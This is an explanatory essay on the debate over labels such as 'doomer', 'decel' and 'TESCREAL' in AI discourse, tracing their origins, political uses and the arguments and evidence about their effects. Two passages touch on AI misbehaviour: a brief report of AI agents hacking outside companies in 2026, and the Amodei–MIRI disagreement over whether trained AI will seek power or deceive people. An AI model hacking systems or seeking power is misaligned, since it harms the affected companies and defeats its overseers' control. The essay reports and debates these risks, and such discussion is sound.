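# The norm against labels such as "doomer", "decel" and "TESCREAL" in AI debates

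## What the norm asks, and where "doomer" and "decel" came from

Under the norm against labels in AI debates, people should not apply hostile group names to each other or accept them. They should instead say what they expect AI to do and which policies they want.

A label here is a name that outsiders or opponents apply to people, rather than one a group chose for itself. The labels at issue are mostly insulting. "Doomer" means someone who thinks AI may or will cause human extinction, though people disagree about its exact sense. "Decel", from "decelerate", means someone who wants AI development slowed. "TESCREAL" is an acronym that critics built from the names of seven movements they regard as one bundle. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is among those who argue for refusing such labels.

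The norm covers three acts. The first is calling someone else by a label, as when an official dismisses a critic of the industry as a doomer. The second is calling oneself by it, in earnest or as a joke. The third is accepting it when someone else uses it. Suppose an opponent calls someone a decel, and they reply that decels only want safety tests first. They have corrected the opponent about the policy but accepted the name. Someone following the norm would instead say "I want safety tests before release". A writer who would never call a stranger a doomer may still call themselves one with some pride.

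### The people in the argument

Many of the people given these labels belong to, or are close to, one of two communities. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI, and gathers chiefly on the site LessWrong. Its concern with AI began early in the field's history. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on the technology industry's recent ideologies, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded turned to AI risk in 2005, before LessWrong existed.

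Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were among its main causes as it grew. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI safety became a major focus more recently, above all for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

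People in both communities talk about p(doom), meaning a person's estimated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give the same figure may have different catastrophes in mind. The term probably comes from a 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. It reached a wider audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and while prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were publicly warning about AI.

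Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement opposed to them that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and AI above all, developed as fast as possible.

### "Doomer"

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In March 2008 the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* reported on internet forums about "peak oil", the point at which the world's oil supply would begin to fail, and the social collapse that members expected to follow. "Doomer" was already in use there, at least in part as a name that members chose for themselves. One forum member, Paul Chefurka, ran a website that urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their homes and consider not having children. Another contributor, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

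The term became more negative over the next decade. In 2014 *The New York Times* listed "doomers" among the names critics called the writer Paul Kingsnorth and his sympathizers, who had given up on the idea of progress. By 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan were mocking various groups with caricatures whose names ended in "-oomer", after "boomer". Their doomer first appeared in September 2018 as a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who, Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in *The Atlantic*, had "simply stopped trying".

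The word "doomer" spread well beyond the internet to general readers through commentary on a 2019 essay about climate change. In the essay, published in *The New Yorker*, Jonathan Franzen argued that people should stop pretending they could avert a climatic catastrophe. In 2020 the BBC wrote about self-described "climate doomers" who treated a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, as something close to a manifesto. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked the paper's "doomist framing", saying it led to the same inaction as outright denial. Mann wanted more done about the climate and faulted the doomers for giving up.

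The word's older association with resignation fits the AI sense poorly, because the people whom others call AI doomers mostly want something done. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The older uses also suggest exaggeration. Noahpinion's *Don't be a doomer*, a blog post about Covid and climate pessimists, describes doomers as people with "fringe" beliefs and "extravagant claims" that the evidence doesn't support. Readers who see the word in an argument about AI may well associate the person with both resignation and exaggeration before learning what that person believes.

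No one knows who first called someone a doomer for their views on AI, or when. The word's general sense was widespread by 2019, and the rationalist community had used "doom" in talking about AI since at least 2009, so several people could have independently started applying "doomer" to views on AI. The AI sense became common around 2022 and 2023. By December 2023 it was familiar enough for Santiago Cortés to include it in *E/acc rising* in a catalog of identity labels then fashionable among technologists, defining AI doomers as people "who think AI advancement will bring a tragic end to humanity".

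That definition uses the word "will", but other people used different criteria. Some reserved "doomer" for people with a p(doom) of 80% or more, while others applied it to nearly anyone in the cluster of views around Yudkowsky. Some staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, and at neighboring offices in Berkeley used it among themselves as a handy term for a real group of beliefs. On Twitter, most people who used it meant it mockingly.

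### "Decel" and the start of e/acc

"Decel" has a shorter history, almost all of it within e/acc. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the movement's first known posts to May 31 and June 1, 2022, in its entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. A handful of Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", and one of them published a newsletter defining it. On July 10, two of the founders, who wrote as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, published a longer set of tenets. They took the idea of accelerationism from the British philosopher Nick Land, whose theories concern capitalism and social collapse, and made the name a play on effective altruism.

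Santiago Cortés summarizes the manifesto as saying that the engine of capitalism and technology "cannot be stopped". This claim supposedly rests on the second law of thermodynamics and treats the universe as an optimization process that produces ever-expanding life. Beff Jezos described the first announcement as something of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, still added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum-computing engineer at Google who had founded an AI hardware company.

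E/acc was always clearer about its opponents than about its program, and it called those opponents "decels". The New Atlantis explains that the word is short for "decelerationists", people e/acc saw as passive and overly cautious about the future. AI safety was the nearest example, but the essay's typical decel is an employee of a big technology company who has settled for promotions over making history. On this account, the word described a temperament as much as a position on AI. The founders did not reject all safety work. Bayeslord called reliability engineering valuable, then said that e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

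The first use of "decel" is as obscure as that of "doomer" in its AI sense, but the word had spread beyond Twitter by late 2023. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), a July 29 post on the dictionary's blog, illustrates the noun with a passage from the technology news site TechCrunch dated November 20, 2023, about eighteen months after e/acc's first posts. The TechCrunch writer applied it to people like Elon Musk who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and added that decels still want to build AI, but with more care.

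The blog itself defines a decel, without e/acc's sneer at timid people, as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are moving fast enough to be likely to cause very serious problems, and who thinks "that progress should be deliberately slowed down". This definition combines a forecast with a policy, and the two don't always go together. Someone may want a slowdown to protect jobs without expecting a disaster, or may expect a disaster and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because a rival country would not join it. The mismatch has already led to a quarrel over whether people who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were decels.

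### Who uses the words now

David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who served as the White House's AI czar until March 2026, is the official most closely tied to "doomer". In 2025, at an Amazon conference in Washington, he criticized a "doomer cult" and dismissed a forecast that AI could push unemployment to 20%. Struyk reported the speech for CNN in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*. Sacks later described a larger "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed well-funded network behind the alarm about AI.

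Fortune (2025) examined that phrase in November. It cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI-safety groups, who describes an "inflated ecosystem" that wealthy donors run from the top down. Adelstein, an interviewee, answered that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister", and that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs. If Adelstein is right, donors worried about extinction explain little of the public's unease. In January 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported that Sacks had made much the same complaint in ordinary words.

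In September 2026 "doomer" moved to the center of national politics. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies, and President Trump responded on September 14 with a barrage of social media posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) quotes him calling the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". The article's headline uses the phrase "war on AI doomers" without putting "doomers" in quotation marks, so the label there is the journalist's own.

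Other writers handled the word "doomer" in different ways that month. One headline for *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), an opinion column in the *Washington Examiner*, opens with "Doomers" as a plain noun, as one might write "Democrats". Forlini kept some distance, writing that people often brand the fear of extinction as "AI doomerism". *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) puts the word in quotation marks and reports that Trump was trying to recast advocates of a slowdown as doomers.

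That last use shows how far the meaning had drifted. In 2023, "decel" meant a person who wanted a slowdown, and "doomer" meant a person with a certain expectation about the end of humanity. By September 2026, "doomer" could mean either. If the word is used loosely enough to include anyone who thinks AI may cause extinction, it describes most Americans. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

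The administration also turned "effective altruism", a name the movement chose for itself, into something close to a label. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. A memo by a political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* quotes its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo names Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as one of the people who built the movement's network.

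Dario Amodei has denied being a member of the effective altruism movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Both rejected the label, though the alleged ties are partly real. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep links between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. Hostility to the movement also comes from outside Trump's side. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

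"Decel" is now the rarer word, and its most striking recent use is against the people who made it popular. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 named Beff Jezos a "patron saint", and much of the industry went on to support Trump. 404 Media later applied the insult to Trump in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* does the same with "doomer", although the administration's vice president had warned in February 2025 against "hand-wringing about safety". Basu, by contrast, calls Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start". A reader could not work out Trump's AI policy from these labels alone.

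## How a label changes an argument

Supporters of the norm think hostile labels do harm even when clearly defined, because people who have labeled an opponent tend to keep arguing about the opponent rather than the issue.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, came closest to stating the norm as a rule. Just after *Forbes* revealed who Beff Jezos was, he wrote that people who insist everyone outside e/acc must be a doomer, a decel or some other enemy make it "completely impossible to have a conversation". He urged the moderates who had adopted the name e/acc to state their own positions and reasons instead. No single post of his seems to set out the whole norm. This one deals with "doomer" and "decel" but not "TESCREAL", and he directs the advice at his opponents.

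He doesn't always keep to it either. The same post calls e/acc a "Waluigi", after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's malicious double, because he thinks the movement defined itself by inverting effective altruism. More recently, in *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz defended calling some self-described AI optimists "pessimistic", arguing that they are calm only because they expect AI to stay weak. They object to this outsider's label, and his answer was "Sorry, no", but the label at least comes with a specific claim that they can dispute.

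### From a forecast to a side

An estimate of the danger from AI should change with the evidence. Someone who says "given the arguments I've seen, I think the odds are bad" is giving their current estimate. Calling them a "doomer" describes what kind of person they are, which people expect to change much less.

Within the rationalist community, the main complaint about "doomer" is that it turns a set of views into a group. People tend to believe what those around them believe, so views about AI already come in clusters. Once one cluster has a name, everyone else becomes a "not-doomer", and some people have already begun to call a rival cluster "foomers". Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk from AI then also has to leave a group. Outsiders also use "doomer" far more than the people it describes do, and people who feel mocked are harder to have a discussion with.

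"Rationalist" is also a group name, and its members mostly don't mind it. On this argument, it differs from a label like "doomer" because its members chose it and it describes a broad outlook that people seldom drop. A forecast about AI is narrow, and the evidence for it changes every few months.

An exchange from early 2026 shows how "doomer" can shift from meaning a person with a certain forecast to meaning a member of a team. A commentator on X listed bad news about AI safety, including the resignation of Anthropic's head of safeguards, and concluded that it had been a "good week for the doomers". Mowshowitz replied in *AI #156 Part 2* that it was a very bad week for everyone, and added, "I don't want to be right." Such news is frightening for people who hold the forecast, and it counts as a win for them only if they are a team.

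Skeptics on LessWrong answered that the tribalism comes from social media, where people perform for their followers, and that giving up one word would change almost nothing. Events in the autumn of 2023 give them some support. In November OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, and the argument over AI risk turned much nastier within two weeks. Eli Tyre observed that tribalism had risen on all sides. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #40*, agreed, but thought the accelerationists were much worse, since they were equating anyone worried about advanced AI with "terrorists and cultists and crazies". A few days later he wrote that people were increasingly using "decel" because "doomer" no longer seemed insulting enough. The harsher label caught on after the argument had turned nastier, which suggests that labels were partly a result of the hostility, though they may also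 have made it worse.

### Names in place of answers

Around the start of June 2023, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Paul Crowley then summarized the case for worry in two claims, that people will probably soon build something much smarter than all of us and that this seems pretty dangerous. He advised readers that they could ignore anyone who called them names online without making clear which claim they rejected.

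Calling someone a "doomer" doesn't show which of their claims the speaker rejects. One critic may think superhuman AI is a century away, while another may expect it in three years and think it will be easy to control. They disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, yet both can call the same person a doomer.

At about the same time, Alyssa Vance made the stronger claim that safety advocates were winning people over partly because they had spent years writing out their arguments, while most skeptics offered name-calling, amateur psychoanalysis and "Twitter dunks". About a dozen people replied with more of the same, and by Vance's count none seriously tried to rebut the claim. Mowshowitz looked at the replies and agreed with the count.

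The sample is lopsided, because a post that accuses people of name-calling is likely to attract name-callers, and because both Vance and Mowshowitz were on the side under attack. Vance also said that serious rebuttals existed, but guessed that they were outnumbered perhaps a thousand to one. The episode shows that some people use insults instead of answering an argument, but not how many of them would have answered it if they hadn't had the insult to use.

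The founders of e/acc were fairly open about preferring a fight. In a live audio discussion in March 2023, transcribed as *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos described the movement as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", built to counter what its members called the "decel psyop" (psychological operation, or propaganda). Someone who thinks an argument is propaganda has a reason to fight it but no particular reason to answer it. But Bayeslord also complained that the other side told builders that any progress might end the world, made them responsible for solving the problem, and then said it had no solution.

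By that December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was offering Jezos a debate. According to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Jezos refused and accused Patel of "crypto grift". Patel offered to debate live without a moderator, and Jezos refused again. Jezos had earlier pulled out of a debate with the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, but was now promising to debate Connor Leahy, another prominent critic of fast AI development.

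Mowshowitz made a mistake of his own in the same post. He followed Yudkowsky in concluding that there was little factual disagreement to debate, because both sides expected Jezos's program to replace humanity and Jezos thought that was good. Readers on LessWrong objected that he had relied on Yudkowsky's account of Jezos's views. They quoted the e/acc manifesto's claim that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning ones with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. That is a prediction, and Yudkowsky's side had grounds to dispute it. One reader called this a central crux. Another blamed the tone of the whole debate for Mowshowitz missing it after spending so long on Jezos.

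The correction took a few quoted sentences, and it let the two sides argue about something other than each other. It is probably the best small example of what the norm is meant to achieve. It also shows that dropping the insults would not be enough, since Mowshowitz had misread Jezos while trying to describe a belief.

### Who counts as a decel

Many of the people whom e/acc calls decels like technology very much. Mowshowitz estimated, without a survey, that the group was above the 95th percentile of the population in enthusiasm for it. When the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla joined the attacks on them in late 2023, Mowshowitz replied that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI strongly favored nuclear power and most other things people could build. Readers can easily check the general point against what these people write.

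Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for nuclear power clearly refutes the label if "decel" means a timid person who dislikes progress, but not if it means anyone who wants AI slowed. People who use the word can switch between these senses, applying it to anyone who wants AI slowed and then criticizing them as timid or opposed to progress. Yudkowsky's views on reactors then can't exempt him from the label. Once 404 Media had applied the word to Trump as well, it covered people who shared almost no views on AI.

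Mowshowitz thought the "decel" label would hurt the people using it. Those who framed the choice as "e/acc vs. decel" were betting that nobody would choose to be a decel, and he expected that bet to fail outside "a particular section of Twitter and Silicon Valley". He wrote that even the more reasonable e/acc positions were unpopular with the public, and that the movement was insulting the libertarian technologists who were otherwise its natural allies.

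A label can also mislead people about those who adopt it willingly. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles shared the position he attributed to Jezos, that human extinction would be acceptable. The rest were using a label that could lead others to attribute that position to them.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a long essay that acknowledged existential risk, argued for technology in general, and proposed favoring the kinds that help people defend themselves. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #40* that both people worried about AI and e/acc supporters reacted warmly. Buterin called his idea "d/acc", where the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. The short name did no obvious harm in this case, where Buterin had chosen it himself and attached it to a detailed position.

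### Amodei's "doomerism"

The hardest case for the norm is Dario Amodei, who shares much of the worry about AI. He published his essay on January 26, 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). The essay describes AI as a serious danger to civilization and criticizes policymakers who deny that there are any risks at all. Kahn thought it a must-read, more for its remedies than for its warnings.

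Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives three rules for discussing AI's risks, the first of which is "Avoid doomerism." He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". His impression is that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He argues that they sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says a backlash followed and the issue became polarized, so that by 2026 politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities even though the danger was closer.

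Amodei wants people to be sober and to stick to facts, which is close to the norm. He holds optimists to the same standard, writing in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom. But he departs from the norm by giving the fault a group name.

Harlan Stewart answered Amodei in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an interview with Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but he was speaking for himself. If he thought doom was inevitable, Stewart said, "I would just be relaxing." He agreed that telling people that nothing could save them would be self-fulfilling, but he denied that his side was telling them that.

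Stewart puts the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at between 60% and 90%. If someone built such a system tomorrow with current methods, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%. His overall figure is lower because people might decide not to build it, and most of his optimism comes from that possibility. So someone can have a very high p(doom) and still firmly believe that people can prevent the catastrophe. Stewart wanted Amodei to address whether the risk is high enough to justify a change of course, such as a pause.

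This reply works well against the first half of Amodei's definition but less well against a later passage, where he says that many who adopt doomerism hold a narrower belief, that the way companies train powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power or deceive people. This claim is about what happens if someone builds the system, and Stewart's figure of over 90% comes fairly close to it. Amodei does argue against this claim. He thinks the pessimists mistake a loose story about incentives for proof, and that they assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a range of humanlike motives from their training data.

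MIRI's side answered that too, and Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers used the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is simple to explain, he said, and a superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous. Both men could state this disagreement without the word "doomerism", and readers who took the word to mean fatalism would not know that the disagreement existed. Amodei accepts a milder version of the worry, in which unpredictable training sometimes produces an AI that is coherent, persistent and destructive. Much of his disagreement with Stewart is about how likely that is and what to do about it now.

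Stewart also complained that Amodei doesn't say whom he means, "so no one can defend themselves". Amodei did name someone on the other side of the question, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a footnote as someone who believes AI models won't do anything dangerous unprompted. If he had named a doomer, readers could have compared his description with that person's writing. Without a name, they can't tell whether he is criticizing anonymous social media accounts or MIRI's researchers, and Shapira suspected that he was using the accounts to discredit the researchers.

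Mowshowitz called Amodei's essay good in many respects and a mildly encouraging sign about Anthropic, but he thought Amodei had used "doomerism" as "a slur or at minimum an ad hominem attack". He also disputed Amodei's account of the backlash, which he blamed mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He conceded part of Amodei's case, agreeing that there had been overreach and that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake. He then turned the charge of quasi-religious thinking on Marc Andreessen for describing AI as the "Philosopher's Stone".

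### Experiments on other labels

No published experiment appears to have tested "doomer", "decel" or "TESCREAL". The nearest evidence concerns other words.

In 1999 the psychologists Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told 115 children, aged five and seven, about imaginary people. For example, the children heard that Rose eats a lot of carrots. Half of them then heard a noun, "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard that she eats carrots whenever she can. The descriptions contain practically the same information, but the children who heard the noun thought Rose's habit was more likely to continue over time and in different situations.

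This result matches the worry that a noun makes a changeable belief look like a fixed trait. But the subjects were young children, and nobody was arguing with Rose, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among adults who disagree about AI. "Carrot-eater" is also not an insult, so if the noun form causes the effect, a more polite replacement for "doomer", such as "AI pessimist", should make a belief look permanent too.

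In 2015, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed the use of labels such as "denier" and "alarmist" in the climate debate, a closer parallel to the AI debate. They argued that such labels polarize people and hinder constructive discussion. Their critical review has the same limitation as the OpenAI episode. People who already dislike each other are more likely to use labels, and without an experiment, a review can't show whether the labels caused the hostility or resulted from it.

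The clearest result against the norm comes from the psychologist Michael Wood, who in 2016 tested whether calling something a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less. In one experiment, 150 people rated historical and speculative claims no less likely under the heading "conspiracy theories" than under "ideas". In another, 802 people read a news article about an invented political scandal. Those who saw the accusations called "conspiracy theories" believed them about as much as those who saw them called "corruption allegations". Wood had expected the label to matter. He suggested that films and television may have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the phrase so loosely that it has lost its force.

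"Doomer" may have lost its force in the same way. Shapira told Stewart that when he raises the idea of AI killing everyone with people outside the technology industry, roughly three-quarters nod along, which is why he thinks the label is workable. These are one man's conversations, but they fit Wood's finding better than they fit the fear that a mocking name will make the public dismiss the idea.

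However, Wood measured belief in a claim, whereas "doomer" labels a person. Readers might still think AI is dangerous but stop listening to someone called a doomer. To test this, a researcher could give two groups the same argument for slowing AI down, describing its writer to one group as a doomer and to the other as someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction. The useful measurement would be how many people in each group could repeat the argument accurately and say which step they rejected.

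## "TESCREAL": a history of ideas or a term of abuse?

Calling someone a doomer or a decel describes what that person expects or wants, but people who use the label "TESCREAL" are also making a claim about history. They hold that seven movements form one family, which includes both doomers and accelerationists. They also hold that this family explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task.

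The seven parts, roughly in order of appearance, are:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to give themselves much longer lives, better minds or new senses, and perhaps become a new "posthuman" species.
- Extropianism: the first organized transhumanist movement, which Max More founded and which was most active around 1990.
- Singularitarianism: AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence (the "singularity"), and people should help this happen.
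- Cosmism: in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, people will merge with technology, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: the outlook of the rationalist community.
- Effective altruism: the movement to do the most good.
- Longtermism: the priority on the long-run future.

Some of the movements named in the acronym are unfamiliar even to people it is supposed to describe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, even though he was apparently supposed to be great friends with them.

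### Where the acronym came from

In late 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, approached the philosopher Émile Torres about writing a paper on how eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity, had influenced the push for AGI. Torres is a former longtermist and now a fierce critic of the movement. At a 2023 live event, transcribed as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that in their drafts they kept having to remind readers which movements someone had belonged to. The usual example was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for early work on extinction risks, who had ties to nearly all of them. With an acronym, they could simply write "the TESCREAList Bostrom".

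Accounts differ on who coined "TESCREAL". Torres claimed sole credit in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, while describing the paper as joint work. The publisher who introduced the live event credited both Torres and Gebru. So does DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, which dates the term to 2023. Torres's account is the most specific, and the others may credit both people because they wrote the paper together. The word was public by the spring of 2023, about a year before the journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024.

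### What the paper argues

According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, engineers can evaluate a system that has a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres then ask why the field so often treats building AGI as an unquestioned goal. As DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes it, their answer is that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. They also argue that these developers' systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" helps the developers avoid accountability.

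Transhumanism connects eugenics to the other TESCREAL ideologies. Torres distinguishes a first wave of eugenicists, who tried to control which people had children, from a second wave, who hoped to alter people directly once genetic engineering appeared in the 1970s. Julian Huxley connects the first wave to transhumanism, a word he popularized in 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The thinking was that if people could perfect the human species, they might as well go beyond it.

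After that, the argument depends on particular people and institutions. Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement before becoming leading singularitarians. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", worked at Yudkowsky's institute. He got the term from his former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

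Torres argues that these people share a picture of the future in which superintelligent AI ends scarcity and death, and posthumans, many of them digital, settle the universe. Doomers and accelerationists disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Torres told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that their disagreement was a family dispute, vicious but between people who share almost everything else.

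There is good evidence that these ideas influenced at least some of the companies. Religion News Service quotes Sam Altman saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the ideas explain the race as a whole. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the same outlet that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres has challenged Lazar to explain the race without mentioning all seven ideologies. But even if nobody could, that would show only that each ideology played some part. Torres had already accepted in 2023 that Microsoft and Google also sought profit.

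### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres has defined the word in at least three ways. The Truthdig article first applies it to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Further down, the article applies it to "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with William MacAskill and Altman among the examples. In a later essay for skeptics of the acronym, Torres says a TESCREAList must believe that people ought to create a posthuman species, either by transforming themselves or by building AI successors.

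These definitions cover very different people. A nurse who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong has links to two of the ideologies, so she is a TESCREAList under the second definition but not under the third, unless she also hopes for posthumans. The second definition also invites guilt by association, because someone can have a link to a movement without sharing its beliefs.

Gebru seems to draw the boundary differently again. At the Truthdig event she said that the last three movements in the acronym, the "REAL" part, did not have to be transhumanist, and that the common thread was a wish to maximize some kind of utility. Globaia, in a digest of the paper for general readers, adds that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. This caveat makes the paper's claim more modest, but it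 also makes the label "TESCREAList" a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

### Do the movements disagree too much?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, agrees with part of the account. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting, the freedom to criticize rulers and equality under the law. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, Brennan argues, likewise share unspoken assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who knows nothing about transhumanism may find the argument between them baffling, and the idea of a common bundle can help.

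Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres makes a similar distinction in a separate FAQ, writing that they have never called every effective altruist a TESCREAList and that those who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed this but thought Brennan had described the usual practice accurately. The definition based on links gives that view some support.

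Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier essay, which listed the belief that the future will soon get very strange among the things Andreessen and Yudkowsky have in common. If the later description is right, Andreessen and Yudkowsky share less than the essay suggested.

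Torres answers with a different pair, Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder known as Beff Jezos. Both want superintelligence to spread through the universe. Verdon wants it as soon as possible and, Torres says, doesn't mind if it replaces humanity, while Yudkowsky wants to wait until people know how to give it human values. Torres calls this the "narcissism of small differences" and imagines a six-foot map of ideologies on which the two men are almost together, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away.

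Grouping people under "TESCREAL" works if the basis is their views about the very distant future. But Yudkowsky and Verdon hold nearly opposite views on whether to allow a new AI system next year.

Torres also describes both men as favoring human extinction. Brennan strongly disputes this, calling Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as survival. Brennan thinks a digital copy with their memories and personality could still be Ozy, while Torres thinks humanity would have died out if posthumans replaced biological humans. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries, and Torres and Brennan can debate it without the term "TESCREAL".

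Brennan and Torres also disagree about whether these ideas are dangerous. Torres points to thought experiments such as Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better for one person to suffer 50 years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that academic ethics is full of repugnant hypotheticals and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. A forum reader objected that Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, had committed one of the largest frauds in history and probably wouldn't have done so without the movement. Another reader thought overconfidence and weak controls had led him to it, as they had other fraudsters.

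### Conspiracy theory and guilt by association

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym from the left in June 2023. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports a progressive form of transhumanism. They argued that Gebru and Torres were using a "conspiracy framework", in which a Silicon Valley elite promotes a toxic set of ideas through companies, universities and nonprofits. They agreed with some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, but said the account ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

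A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found the charge of conspiracy theorizing unfair. The commenter conceded that including cosmism was a stretch, but said that the other movements plainly overlap and that most of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter also considered it ordinary politics to group people in an unflattering way. This seems right, within limits, since a historian can trace who worked with whom without supposing that they plotted anything.

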